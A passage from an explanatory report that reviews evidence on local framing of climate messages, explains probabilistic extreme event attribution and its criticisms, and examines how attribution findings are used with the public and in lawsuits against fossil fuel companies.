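The simplest reason is that most people are already convinced. Average belief in the 63-country study was 85.7 out of 100 before participants read any message, and the near message raised it most among people who were uncertain. Actual disasters may have more effect. Newell reports that the share of Australians who were "very concerned" about climate change rose from 24% in 2018 to 42% in 2022, and thinks this was almost certainly linked to the bushfires of 2019–20. But he doubts that calling the change a fall in psychological distance explains anything.

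The four dimensions also don't change together as the theory assumes. Keller and colleagues describe a study of questions that British pupils aged 10 to 12 asked about climate change. The children tended to picture present harm as happening far away and harm close to home as happening in the future. American engineering students showed a similar pattern. So a message that makes harm feel closer in time may make it feel farther away in space, or the reverse.

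This makes the experiments hard to interpret too. If one group reads about harm in the United States and another about harm in Indonesia, the stories differ in more than distance. American readers know the United States better, may identify more with the people there and may assume that the country can afford to rebuild. Any of these could explain a difference between the groups.

Another difficulty is that a local effect can look small. In a survey of Swiss and British residents, Brügger and his colleagues found that people rated the global risks of climate change higher than the local ones, and that their support for climate policy was especially tied to the global risks. Reynolds describes similar results, in which people who expected serious consequences for society but mild ones for themselves strongly supported climate policy. That makes sense if they care about other people. A campaign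 that talks about wetter weather in one town instead of a threat to hundreds of millions of people may be giving up its better argument.

People may also defend themselves against a threat that feels too close. When Brügger analysed his second experiment further, he found that the local account made people see more risk and feel more willing to act, but it also made them dislike what they were reading, which reduced both. Opposing effects like these can cancel out, so an experiment may show no average difference even when both effects are real. In interviews in a flood-prone part of northern Germany, some residents deliberately kept climate change at a distance because they found its consequences overwhelming.

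### The advice outlived the evidence

Van Valkengoed and colleagues also collected communication guides that recommended talking about local impacts, including guides for scientists, health workers, government staff and astronauts. According to Grist, only 6% of the guides mentioned that the strategy lacked solid evidence.

Newell's article gives one reason the idea has survived. He admits that he has often used psychological distance in his own talks because it starts a conversation and engages people who are hard to reach. So the idea may be good for getting attention even if it is a poor explanation of why people don't act. Campaigners who see an audience pay more attention when their own town is named can easily conclude that distance had kept those people from acting.

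Van Valkengoed worries that the advice could do harm as well as waste effort. If campaigners keep saying that the public sees climate change as a distant problem, people may conclude that nobody else cares and do less themselves. In her review, she recommends talking more about how many people already see the problem as here and now. The evidence for this isn't strong either, although it sounds sensible. In one exercise in the 63-country study, researchers told participants how many of their compatriots considered climate change an emergency, and it had no effect on belief, policy support or willingness to share. This didn't quite test her proposal, because participants weren't told how near those compatriots thought the harm was.

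### When to try it, and how to tell that it failed

The case for a near message is strongest with people who are still uncertain about climate change. In Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024), Vlasceanu recommends raising local consequences with them. In her study, the near message raised belief even among fairly sceptical people, but it did little to raise their support for policy. The letter raised policy support among people at almost every level of belief.

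American conservatives may be another suitable audience. In several experiments that Keller and colleagues review, conservatives were less supportive than liberals after reading about distant harm, but the two groups mostly responded alike after reading about closer harm. Not every experiment found this pattern.

Emphasizing nearness also makes more sense when the campaign asks for something local. Nobel and Hiscox worked with an Australian bank that emailed 12,985 homeowners in wildfire-prone areas shortly before the 2023 summer fire season. Half received general advice on protecting their property, and half received a version that named their suburb. Naming the suburb doubled the share who clicked for more information, from 0.48% to 0.96%.

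That is a real effect on behaviour outside a survey, which is rare in this literature, but it amounts to 62 people instead of 31. The researchers also didn't measure whether any of them cleared their gutters. Clearing gutters protects a person's own house, whereas accepting a carbon tax mostly protects other people's. So the result is a good reason to put place names in fire warnings, but much weaker evidence that place names would win votes for cutting emissions.

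Before writing a message to make the harm feel closer, a campaign should ask its audience how close the harm already seems. If most say it is here now, the campaign would probably do better to work on something else. Newell suggests persuading people that they can act and that acting will help, and making the action easier and cheaper.

If the campaign goes ahead, it should randomly assign people to receive the near version, a distant version of the same length, or nothing. It can then ask everyone how close the harm feels and how much they support the policy. If the near version doesn't make the harm feel closer, it has failed at the first step, however many people say they liked it. If it does, but its readers support the policy no more than those who read the distant version, then nearness isn't persuading them, although the message may still be better than sending nothing.

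The campaign should also measure the outcome it wants, both on the day and weeks later. If a campaign for a carbon tax raises belief in climate change but not support for the tax, it has failed, at least for now. The campaign should decide beforehand the smallest gain that would justify the cost, and if that is two or three points, it should test the message on thousands of people. It should look separately at people who doubted climate change to begin with, since a gain among the convinced can hide a loss among everyone else.

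## Linking a particular disaster to emissions

For years, when asked about a particular disaster, scientists tended to say, as Hansen had in 1988, that nobody could blame climate change for any single event. Now they can often publish a number within days, for example that warming made a heatwave five times more likely. They can do this mainly because they now ask how much warming changed the likelihood of such an event, instead of whether warming caused it.

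### From a lawsuit to a heatwave

The Oxford physicist Myles Allen (2003), in *Liability for climate change*, asked whether it would ever be possible to sue anyone for damaging the climate. Floods in Germany had cost an estimated 9 billion euros the summer before, and in New Statesman's view only the problem of attribution was holding back court claims. According to Philip, Kew and colleagues (2020), in *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses*, Allen proposed running climate models both with today's greenhouse gases and for a counterfactual world without human emissions, then comparing how often a given extreme occurred in each.

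A few months later, a heatwave killed thousands of people in Europe, and Allen and two colleagues tried the method on it. Inkstain's *European Heat Wave* (2004), a blog post about their paper, highlighted its most important sentence, which called whether emissions had caused the heatwave in any simple sense "an ill-posed question" because almost any such weather might have happened by chance.

In *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) estimated how much human influence had raised the risk of an extremely hot summer in Europe. Their threshold was an average summer temperature that Europe had exceeded in 2003 but in no other year since records began in 1851. They were more than 90% confident that human influence had at least doubled the risk of exceeding it. The Encyclopedia of the Environment gives their central estimate as a fourfold increase,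 with a range of 2 to 10. In Resilience's *Climate change culprits could face court* (2004), Allen said the human share of the risk was "starting to reach the level where a court might find the emitters responsible".

This technique was first used after thousands of people had already died, and it compared temperatures in the summer of their deaths with 150 years of thermometer readings.

The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) still stated that individual extreme events could not be attributed to outside influences, but added that a change in their probability might be. Both statements are consistent with the earlier work by Stott and his colleagues.

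Early studies linking a disaster to emissions took months or years. Scientific American's *Yes, Climate Change Did Influence Australia’s Unprecedented Bushfires* credits World Weather Attribution, an international group of researchers, with pioneering a way to do them immediately after an event. By 2020 the group had done about two dozen and published its protocol. By the summer of 2026 it was sometimes analysing events before they happened, as in *Fossil fuels are heating America’s 250th birthday* (2026), which covered a heatwave that forecasters were still expecting.

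### Two probabilities and a sliding curve

The method compares two numbers. The first, p1, is the probability in any one year of an event at least as strong as the one that happened, in the present climate. The second, p0, is the probability of the same thing in the counterfactual climate. Two formulas combine them:

- Probability ratio: PR = p1/p0
- Fraction of attributable risk: FAR = 1 − p0/p1

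Suppose a city reaches 40 °C, which now has a 1 in 50 chance of happening each year but would have had a 1 in 400 chance without warming. The probability ratio is then 8, and the fraction of attributable risk is 0.875.

Nobody can find p0 by counting, because hardly any city has 400 years of good records. Researchers instead fit a curve to the records they have, usually the hottest day or wettest spell of each year, and use it to estimate the chance of something rarer. The usual choice is the generalised extreme value distribution:

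P(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

P(x) is the probability that the hottest day of the year is no hotter than x, so the chance of exceeding x is 1 − P(x). The location μ sets the curve's position along the temperature axis, the scale σ sets how much the hottest day varies from year to year, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the most extreme values become rare.

To account for climate change, Philip and colleagues let the location depend on global temperature: μ = μ0 + αT. Here T is the global temperature anomaly, smoothed over four years, and α is how many degrees the local extreme warms for each degree of global warming. The scale and shape stay the same, so the curve shifts towards higher temperatures as the planet warms. For rain, they stretch the curve by a percentage instead, since warmer air can hold more moisture.

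In the invented city, let σ be 1 °C and ξ be zero, so the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/σ)). Without warming, μ is 34.0 °C. Global warming of 1.4 °C, with α at 1.5, raises it to 36.1 °C. At x = 40, the chance of exceeding x is very nearly 1 in 400 without warming and 1 in 50 with it, as above.

The same curve gives the change in intensity for an equally rare event, ΔI = α(T1 − T0), where T1 is the global temperature anomaly now and T0 is the anomaly in the comparison climate. The city's one-in-50-year hottest day is now 40 °C, and without warming it would have been 37.9 °C. "Eight times more likely" and "2.1 °C hotter" describe the same shift, although they sound like findings of very different sizes.

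If the present climate lasted for 400 years, the city would expect eight such heatwaves instead of one, so seven of the eight, or 0.875, would be extra. That fraction describes the set of heatwaves. If a woman in the city dies in one of them, 0.875 is not the chance that warming killed her, because it doesn't account for her age, her top-floor flat or whether anyone checked on her. It also ignores heatwaves below 40 °C, and in the cooler world she might have died in one that reached 38 °C.

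### The eight steps

In the protocol's first step, the trigger, researchers are supposed to choose an event for the severity of its effects, such as the number of people killed, and never for the answer they expect. Philip and colleagues recommend looking at percentage losses as well as absolute ones, so that studies don't focus only on populous and wealthy countries. A weather service or a charity can also ask for a study. Either way, the team has to check that it has enough records, suitable models, local partners and staff.

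Next it defines the event as a single measurement over a fixed area and period, ideally chosen to match the harm. If heat in India mainly hurts people who work outdoors, the afternoon temperature is an obvious choice, whereas a three-day average may suit Europe, where long spells of heat kill old people indoors.

The third step is to look for a trend in the observations. Ideally the team would have 150 years of consistent records, but almost nobody does, and the records can be misleading because weather stations move and clerks misplace decimal points. The team fits the curve, reads off the event's probability in an earlier year and now, and repeats the fit about 1,000 times on resampled data to get a 95% interval. In the studies behind the protocol, the team usually left the event out of the fit, because the event had prompted the study and including a record-breaking day would exaggerate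 the trend.

A trend may have causes other than greenhouse gases. In India, the hottest afternoon of the year has shown no warming trend, apparently because air pollution and irrigation have held temperatures down. So the team turns to climate models, and the fourth step is to test them before use. A model has to be fine-grained enough to represent the event, its extremes have to vary about as much as real ones, and ideally it should produce them for the right physical reasons. The models for India showed strong warming that hadn't happened, so the researchers rejected them. If fewer than two models pass, the protocol doesn't allow a firm conclusion.

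In the fifth step, researchers use the remaining models to compare the present climate with the counterfactual. A model may be wetter or drier than the real world, so they match the event by rarity. In a study of the 2017 floods in Bangladesh, the real rainfall was 14.2 mm a day over ten days, a one-in-11-year event. One model's one-in-11-year rainfall was 16.9 mm a day, so the researchers used that figure as the model's threshold.

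The sixth step, synthesis, combines the models and the observations. If they roughly agree, the team averages them, giving more weight to the more precise results. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the team widens the interval. If the observed and modelled trends are incompatible, as they were for the winds of a 2018 European storm, it gives no combined figure. *Formally combining different lines of evidence in extreme-event attribution* (Otto, Barnes and colleagues, 2024) has since set out a more formal way to do the averaging.

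The first six steps concern the weather, and the seventh is to assess who was exposed to it and how well protected they were. When São Paulo ran short of water, researchers found no trend in the rainfall that supplied the city, but many more people were using the water and each was using more. World Weather Attribution's *Unplanned urbanisation fuels landslide disasters amid emerging rainfall trends* (2026), on landslides in Brazil that killed 72 people, gives urbanisation more prominence than rainfall in its title.

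The last step is wording. Philip and colleagues recommend preparing templates for four possible conclusions, and give an example of each:

| Conclusion | Example | Probability ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| More likely | Extreme rain in Louisiana, 2016 | 2.8 (1.7 to 3.8) |
| Less likely | Cold wave in Peru, 2013 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.21) |
| No change | Drought in Ethiopia, 2015 | Between 0.3 and 5 |
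| Can't tell | Mediterranean heatwave, 2017 | None given |

The third example seems to be in the wrong category. Its range, from about a third as likely to five times as likely, rules out very large changes but is closer to "can't tell" than to "no change". Campaigners and opponents would both be wrong to read it as proof that warming played no part.

When the group wrote "at least" before a number, most popular accounts dropped the words. The group also cites research finding that a numerical range hardly reduces people's trust in a statement, whereas a verbal hedge does. Philip and colleagues preferred words to a number when describing the 2018 heat in the Dutch town of De Bilt. The heat was above the fitted upper limit for 1900, which makes the probability ratio infinite, but that result depends on the assumptions behind the fitted curve, so they called the event extremely unlikely.

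Figures can still change when the press reports them. Fortune (2026) reported that Europe's heat in June 2026 was 200 times more likely than it would have been 20 years earlier. World Weather Attribution's *Fossil fuel emissions have rapidly worsened European heatwaves* (2026) estimates that, compared with 2003, the daytime heat was about 10 times more likely and the night-time heat more than 100 times more likely. The study compares the heat only with 1976 and 2003, when people had already warmed the planet, so its figures don't measure the whole human effect.

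### Britain's heatwaves of 2026

Britain set a May temperature record of 35.1 °C in 2026. A month later, provisional readings passed 37 °C in several places, more than 1.5 °C above the previous June record. Barnes, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Climate change increases heat-health risks from 2026’s May and June heatwaves*, studied both events in England and Wales. In climate models, human-caused warming had made such heatwaves 3 to 7 times more likely and 1.4 to 1.8 °C hotter.

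They also reported that peak temperatures would have been around 3 to 4 °C lower without human-caused warming, about twice the models' figure. They call the model figure conservative because it covers changes only up to the recent past, not 2026. A few missing years seem unlikely to account for the whole gap. World Weather Attribution's *Climate change eclipses La Niña cooling in Australia to drive extreme heatwave* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a January heatwave and noted that the mismatch is larger in other parts of the world. Either the models underestimate how much hot days have warmed, or the observed trend has causes besides greenhouse gases. A careful campaigner would quote the lower figure and mention the higher one.

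The British study also shows why the fraction of attributable risk isn't the share of heat deaths due to warming. Ratios of 3 to 7 correspond to fractions of 0.67 to 0.86. But Barnes and colleagues estimated that share with a separate model of heat and health, and got 59% for May (95% interval 36 to 75%) and 38% for June (22 to 53%). June's share was lower because the heat was so extreme that it would have killed many people even without the warming.

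### How the choice of region and period changes the answer

Averaging over a larger area generally raises the probability ratio. Local ups and downs partly cancel out, so temperatures vary less from year to year, while the warming stays about the same. In the invented city, the 2.1 °C shift made a one-in-50-year day eight times more likely. Suppose the surrounding country warms just as much, but its year-to-year scale σ is 0.7 °C instead of 1 °C. Then its own one-in-50-year day becomes about 20 times more likely, and both ratios are correct for the same warming.

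The season also matters. Barnes and colleagues estimate that heat as extreme as Britain's now occurs about once in 20 years when considered across the whole of England and Wales and at any time in the summer. For some counties at that time of year, they estimate that it occurs less than once in 200 years. The same week could therefore be accurately described as either a one-in-20-year or a one-in-200-year heatwave.

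A researcher could therefore choose the region and dates that gave the most impressive number. One established way of defining events does roughly this by giving more weight to places where the climate signal is clearest. World Weather Attribution instead defines events by their impacts or by how rare the weather was, and its protocol requires the team to record its choices and state which of the two it was aiming for. This makes the choices easier to criticise, though not necessarily correct.

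### Where the method works, and where it struggles

The method works best for extreme heat because heatwaves cover large areas, many places have long temperature records, and models reproduce heatwaves comparatively well. The effect of warming is also large compared with ordinary variation. In the Australian study, researchers found that the heatwave was five times more likely than in a pre-industrial climate. 21st Century Weather describes this as once every 5 years instead of once every 25. The researchers also estimated the effect of La Niña, a natural cooling of the Pacific, which had made the heat roughly 20 to 45% less likely.

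Very extreme heat is harder to express as a ratio because the fitted curve for heat usually has an upper limit. Near that limit, a tiny change in the threshold can turn a ratio of 50 into one of 500. The change in degrees is less sensitive to the threshold.

Small storms are much harder to link to emissions. *Attributing a deadly landslide disaster in southeastern Brazil to human-induced climate change* (2025) concerns a storm in the city of Petrópolis that dropped 252.8 mm of rain in three hours and killed 200 people. Philip and colleagues write that a model typically needs a resolution of about one kilometre to represent such short bursts of rain. Many climate models are far coarser, so researchers often have to study daily rainfall instead, which may be a poor proxy for the short burst that causes a landslide.

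Droughts have several causes, including low rainfall, evaporation and dry soil, and models simulate the land surface poorly, so many studies look at rainfall alone. A drought can also last for years, so even a long record contains few of them. Researchers do sometimes give figures. ClimaMeter (2026), a project that compares present weather with similar past weather, found that climate change had made Europe's summer 2026 drought roughly three times more likely. But Europe has better records than most places, and even a careful study can sometimes establish little, as the range for Ethiopia shows.

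Under the protocol, researchers can't study a disaster where there are no reliable weather records. Satellites haven't filled the gap, because their records are short and often have breaks. The places with the fewest weather stations are often poor, so some of the people with the strongest claim to be victims of climate change are among the least likely to get an estimate of how much emissions contributed to the disaster they suffered.

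### Storylines

The climate scientists Kevin Trenberth and Theodore Shepherd favour a different method, called the storyline approach. Researchers using it take the weather pattern that occurred as given and estimate how much worse warming made its effects. For example, they might estimate how much hotter the air gets under a mass of high pressure stalled over a continent than it would have in 1900, or how much more rain a storm drops when it comes ashore because the air is moister.

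Storylines are attractive because scientists understand the effect of warming on heat and moisture much better than its effect on winds and storm tracks. A probability study has to deal with both. For a rare storm, it may find no detectable change in likelihood even though the warmer air almost certainly added rain, and the public may hear that climate change had nothing to do with it. Storylines also suit campaigners because they are about the disaster people remember, whereas a probability ratio is about a class of events.

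But the storyline approach doesn't show whether such disasters are becoming more common. It would miss any effect of warming on how often the stalled high pressure itself occurs. A town deciding how high to build its flood wall mostly needs to know the probability. Running a model with the day's exact conditions can also mislead. Those conditions were close to ideal for the extreme, so almost any change to them, including warming, may weaken it. Researchers can check for this by also simulating a warmer world. If the event is weaker in both the cooler and the warmer versions, the set-up is probably the cause.

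Philip and colleagues chose probabilities partly because storylines are hard to standardise, and they describe the two approaches as complementary. That seems right, and some recent work falls between them. *Climate change amplified the exceptional March 2026 North America heatwave* (2026), from the French climate laboratory LSCE, used ClimaMeter's method to compare similar pressure patterns in 1950–1987 and 1988–2025. Human warming had already begun in the earlier period, so the comparison probably understates its full effect. The method also depends on having similar past patterns to compare. For a heatwave in western Europe in May 2026, ClimaMeter reported high confidence because the records contained similar events.

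### Criticisms and replies

One criticism is that researchers study a biased sample of events. A cold wave that warming prevented leaves nothing to investigate, so any collection of studies will contain too many events that have become more likely. Philip and colleagues concede this, and add that other researchers often seem to increase the bias by choosing events where they expect a positive result. Studies that follow media demand also favour sudden disasters in places that already get heavy coverage.

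Under the protocol, researchers choose events by their impact and publicise every result equally, including the disappointing ones. This reduces the bias but can't remove it, because nobody requests studies of mild weather. World Weather Attribution (2026) lists studies from the first months of that year on floods in southern Africa, fires in Patagonia, storms around the western Mediterranean and landslides in Brazil. Down To Earth's *Heatwaves were the deadliest climate disasters in 2025* (2025) reports that climate change had worsened 17 of the 22 events from 2025 that the group studied in depth, or made them more likely. That is 77% of the events studied, and the figure can't be applied to all disasters. The bias affects tallies like this much more than it affects the result for a single heatwave.

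Researchers also disagree about how to handle unreliable climate models. Bellprat and several colleagues argued that unreliable simulations lead researchers to overestimate the human influence, and proposed adjusting the models to match the observed trend and variability. Philip and colleagues replied that the adjusted models would no longer provide an independent check on whether greenhouse gases explain the trend. Their solution is to reject models that fail the tests. That is reasonable, although the British and Australian heatwaves suggest that models can pass the tests and still disagree with the observations.

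The best-known complaint is that the group announces results before peer review, as it did after Australia's bushfires of 2019–20. In Science News' *Australia’s wildfires have now been linked to climate change*, Friederike Otto, one of the group's leading members, explained that they wanted the evidence available "at a time when the public is talking about the event". Her colleagues add that journals have already reviewed the method and may not want the twentieth paper applying it to another heatwave. The protocol does call for peer review when a study uses new methods, or when the subject is so disputed that only a reviewed paper would carry weight.

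That defence is good for a heatwave in a country with good weather data, where the team repeats a calculation it has done many times. It is weaker for fires, droughts and small storms, where much depends on choices made for the particular event. Reviewers who approved the method years ago did not see which region the team chose this time or which models it rejected. The protocol requires a scientific report detailed enough for others to repeat the work, so outside scientists can check those choices, though usually not before the headlines appear.

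## Using attribution findings with the public and in court

When an attribution study finds that warming made a heatwave five times more likely, campaigners can use the finding to seek public support for climate policy or to try to make someone pay in court. People tend to accept the number, but it does little to change what they want governments to do. Judges usually need to know whose emissions were responsible, which the finding doesn't establish.

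### Telling people the number

In the small Oxford discussion groups, people found "300% more likely" more striking than "4 times more likely", although the two mean the same thing. Thomas-Walters, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *Communicating the links between climate change and heat waves*, tested this kind of wording on 3,902 American adults. One group read about cheetahs, and everyone else read a short paragraph about the heatwave of July 2023. Six of the seven versions of that paragraph also explained, in different ways, that climate change had made the heat at least five times more likely. The figure came from Climate Central's Climate Shift Index, which estimates how much warming has changed the odds of a day's temperature in a given place.

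The percentage did work slightly better. Among people who read "400% more likely", the share who thought climate change had made the heatwave "a lot" or "extremely" more likely was six percentage points higher than in the cheetah group, and only one point higher than among people who read "5 times more likely".

Explaining the finding increased belief even less. One version said that a warmer planet makes extreme heat more likely and that an area of high pressure had trapped hot air over the country. Another described how scientists had arrived at the number. People who read both explanations were nine points more likely than the cheetah group to think that climate change was making American heatwaves much more likely. That gain was half a point larger than the plain message's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

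By contrast, the plain message had no detectable effect on support for government action, while the mechanism version raised it slightly. So did a version that expressed the number as a length of time, explaining that a heatwave that might once have come every five years now comes at least once a year. That is some reason to try both, but the researchers tested six messages on a long list of outcomes, so one or two small effects could be due to chance. They had also asked whether the government should do more to protect people from heatwaves, and someone can want more air-conditioned shelters while still opposing a carbon tax.

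The same team described a larger experiment, with hypotheses registered in advance, in *Communicating the Impact of Climate Change on Extreme Weather* (Thomas-Walters, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026). They randomly assigned 10,813 people in India, the UK and the US to read one of six texts. One was again about cheetahs, and another described the dangers of heatwaves and floods without mentioning climate change. The other four added a sentence to that description, such as "Scientists say climate change made floods at least 3 times more likely in 2023." Two of the added sentences were about floods and two about heatwaves, and one in each pair said "200% more likely" instead of giving a multiple.

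All four raised the share of people who believed that climate change had made extreme weather much more likely, by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. This time percentages and multiples worked equally well. The description that never mentioned climate change also raised that share, by a little under half as much as the best messages. The researchers had seen the same effect in the American experiment, and suggested that reading about a heatwave reminds people of news reports that blamed it on climate change.

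The messages affected belief more than any other outcome. Three of the four increased worry, but by at most 0.06 standard deviations, which is tiny compared with the ordinary differences between people. Only the two heatwave messages raised support for government action on climate change, by 0.03 standard deviations, and the increase came from the British participants. None of the messages made people more likely to click through to World Weather Attribution's website; 3.2% of participants did so.

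People who read about floods also became more likely to blame climate change for heatwaves, and vice versa. This suggests that readers came away thinking that climate change makes the weather worse in general, and paid little attention to the figure. If so, campaigners needn't worry much about how they phrase the figure. But they shouldn't copy the researchers' sentence, because it covers a whole year of floods, while attribution studies produce figures for particular floods.

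The messages worked better on people who had doubted the link. In India, 82% of participants already thought climate change had made the weather of 2023 much more likely, and only one of the four messages had a detectable effect there. Campaigners had the same difficulty when they tried to make the harm feel closer, because most of the audience already agreed.

### Why believers in the link support climate policy

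These small effects seem to conflict with a much larger survey. *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025) combined the answers of 71,922 people in 68 countries with estimates of how much of each country's population had been exposed to seven kinds of extreme weather in recent decades. Across the five policies in the survey, the share of people who supported a policy "very much" ranged from 82% for protecting forests to 22% for taxing foods such as beef.

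For five of the seven kinds of weather, people in more exposed countries were no more supportive of these policies. People in countries with more wildfires were more supportive and people in countries with more heavy rain were less supportive, but neither pattern held after the researchers adjusted for a country's size and its people's beliefs about climate change. For all seven kinds of weather, people who believed that climate change had made it worse in their own country were more supportive.

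Cologna and colleagues point out that people who already support climate policy may be readier to blame climate change for a flood, so campaigners can't conclude from this that explaining a disaster's cause changes minds. A third factor, such as trust in scientists, could also produce both attitudes. People who trust scientists may accept what they say about both floods and fossil fuels, but telling a distrustful person what caused a flood wouldn't give them that trust.

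Even if the belief does cause the support, a message can raise support only slightly. Suppose raising the belief by one standard deviation raised support by 0.2. The best messages in the three-country experiment raised the belief by 0.14, so they would raise support by less than 0.03, which is too little for most experiments to detect.

The survey is also only weak evidence that living through a disaster changes nothing, because the researchers knew which country people lived in but not whether their own street had flooded. Almost everyone in every country had been through a heatwave, so there was hardly anyone without that experience to compare them with.

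### What Americans already blame on the climate

Campaigners also need to know whether people blame climate change for the kinds of disaster that scientists can link to it. In September 2021, Zanocco, Mote and colleagues asked 1,071 Americans how confident they were that human-caused climate change was making five kinds of extreme event more frequent and severe. In *Comparing public and scientific extreme event attribution to climate change* (2024), they compared the answers with a 2016 US National Academies assessment of how confidently scientists could make the same link.

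| Event | Americans very or extremely confident | Scientific confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wildfires | 47.4% | Low |
| Extreme heat | 41.8% | High |
| Extreme rain and flooding | 37.2% | Medium |
| Hurricanes | 35.5% | Medium |
| Tornadoes | 33.2% | Low |

As a group, the public put the events in roughly the same order as the scientists, apart from wildfires. But the typical respondent matched the scientific rating on two of the five events. That is the score expected from random guessing, because two of the five answers counted as a match for each event.

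The mismatch on wildfires may not be the public's mistake. Scientists rated their confidence as low largely because fires are hard to simulate and the records are poor. Zanocco and colleagues cite research estimating that warming doubled the area burned in the western United States between 1984 and 2015. The survey also took place during a historic fire season.

Democrats were more likely than others to match the scientists on heat, but less likely to on the other four events, because they tended to blame the climate too confidently. Republicans tended to be too reluctant to blame the climate for heat, but did better on tornadoes and wildfires. So a campaign that blames emissions for every tornado will be wrong, even though it will please its supporters. It may also shift blame away from other people. If a hillside collapses onto houses, the officials who allowed building there would probably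 welcome an explanation that blames the climate.

### From one company to one loss

World Weather Attribution's results concern the emissions of humanity as a whole, but a lawsuit has to name a particular defendant. Someone suing an oil company has to show three things, each of which adds uncertainty: that the company's emissions warmed the planet, that this share of the warming made a particular place hotter or wetter, and that the extra heat or rain caused the plaintiff a loss.

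Many climate cases depend on the "but for" test, according to Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025). The court asks whether the claimant would have suffered the harm without the defendant's actions. Courts have dealt with similar problems in asbestos cases, where showing that asbestos causes cancer does not prove that it caused a particular worker's cancer.

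Courts could instead divide the liability. If warming tripled the risk of a flood, it accounts for two-thirds of that risk, so the emitters would together owe two-thirds of the damage. For a flood that cost $1 million, a company responsible for 1% of the warming would owe about $6,700. This approach suits a harm with thousands of contributors, but some jurisdictions restrict it, and judges may prefer the familiar "but for" test.

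Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, set out to meet that test. They took a public database of the emissions from fossil fuel companies and the products they sell, and worked through the chain in three steps:

1. They used a simple climate model to estimate global temperature with all emissions, then again with one company's emissions removed. The difference is that company's contribution.
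2. They used the results of 80 larger simulations to translate the global change into a change in the five hottest days of the year in each region.
3. They used past data on heat and economic growth to estimate how much income each region lost. A tropical region loses more than one percentage point of growth for each extra degree on those days, though growth recovers within two or three years.

Chevron, for example, accounts for about 0.025 °C of the warming by 2020. Between 1991 and 2020, extreme heat from its emissions very likely cost the world between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion. The central estimate for Saudi Aramco is $2.05 trillion. For all 111 companies in the analysis, it is $28 trillion, with a range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion.

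Callahan and Mankin conclude that the scientific case for climate liability is "closed". That seems too strong to me, given what a claimant still has to prove. Their method estimates a region's lost income, but a court has to decide what happened to a particular farm or hospital. They also hold everything except the climate constant, including the oil trade, so when they remove Chevron's emissions they assume that no other company would have sold the oil instead. A defendant will say that another company would have, in which case the world without Chevron would have been nearly as hot. The judge would have to decide whether that is a good excuse, which is a question of law rather than climate science.

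### Heatwaves with names attached

Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, stopped one step earlier, at the weather. They took 226 heatwaves from 2000 to 2023 from an international disaster database, kept the 213 that passed their statistical tests, and applied a version of World Weather Attribution's method to each. Then they used a climate model to estimate how much each of 180 fossil fuel and cement producers had warmed the planet, and so how much each had contributed to every heatwave.

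Warming had made all 213 more likely, and 55 of them at least 10,000 times more likely. The 180 producers accounted for about half of the increase in intensity. Fourteen of them contributed roughly as much to global warming as the other 166 together, which helps a claimant who wants a short list of defendants. However, the largest of the 14 is the former Soviet Union, which can no longer be sued.

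A single producer's emissions can make a heatwave thousands of times more likely while barely raising its temperature. Carbon Brief's *Study links world’s top oil and gas firms* reports that Saudi Aramco's emissions made 51 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely, and made the heatwaves 0.04 °C hotter on average. The increase in likelihood is so large because the researchers compare the company's effect with the probability before industrialisation, which for some heatwaves was almost zero. If a heatwave's annual probability rose from one in a billion to one in a hundred, it became ten million times more likely. A company responsible for a thousandth of that increase made the heatwave 10,000 times more likely than it originally was, even though everyone else was responsible for the remaining 99.9%.

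Quilcaille and colleagues conclude that even the smallest producer on their list emitted enough to make possible 16 heatwaves that would otherwise have been virtually impossible. To meet the "but for" test, a claimant must instead show that a heatwave would not have happened without that producer's emissions. It almost certainly would have happened anyway, but been very slightly cooler. In court, the claimant's lawyer will therefore cite the 10,000 figure, and the company's lawyer will respond with the 0.04 °C figure.

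The climate scientist Karsten Haustein, who did not work on the study, told Scientific American, "We absolutely can allocate blame, and we absolutely should." The magazine added that many of the estimates for single companies remain very uncertain, largely because the most extreme heatwaves are so rare. The database also has large gaps. Only nine of its 226 heatwaves were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, so people there will find it harder to use this evidence.

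### What claimants say, and what courts have done

Some claimants claim more than the science supports. Multnomah County in Oregon is suing ExxonMobil and other companies over the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. In its complaint, quoted by Callahan and Mankin, the county says the heat "was not a natural weather event" and was a "direct and foreseeable result" of the companies' decisions to sell fossil fuels. Quilcaille and colleagues estimate that warming made the American part of that heatwave 3.1 °C hotter (range 1.4 to 5.1 °C) and at least seven times more likely. That is strong evidence that emissions made it much worse. But no single producer added more than 0.18 °C to any heatwave they studied, and the weather pattern that trapped the hot air also contributed to the 2021 heatwave.

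Storm damage is harder to attribute than heat damage. A group of towns in Puerto Rico claims that fossil fuel companies were "more than a substantial cause" of the hurricanes that devastated the island in 2017, but Callahan and Mankin's calculations cover only heat. Catanoso explains in *Study in Nature lays out new pathway to assess climate liability* that a victim of Hurricane Helene, which flooded the Appalachian Mountains in 2024, would also have to prove that warming had heated the Gulf of Mexico, that the storm had picked up more moisture as a result, and that this had made the floods worse.

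Judges can also refuse to hear a climate case. In 2018 a court dismissed New York's claim against five fossil fuel companies, ruling that judges shouldn't make climate policy. Better attribution science doesn't overcome that objection. People have filed more than 100 climate-related lawsuits a year since 2017, on many legal theories. As of May 2025, only a small fraction had succeeded, and Insurance Journal reported that none of those successes had led to liability damages.

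Later that month, a German court decided one of the best-known claims against a single emitter. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, lives in the Peruvian city of Huaraz, below a lake that has grown as the glacier above it melts. Ice or rock falling into the lake could flood the city. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE for about €17,000 towards flood protection. The sum was 0.47% of the expected cost, matching an estimate of RWE's share of the world's industrial emissions.

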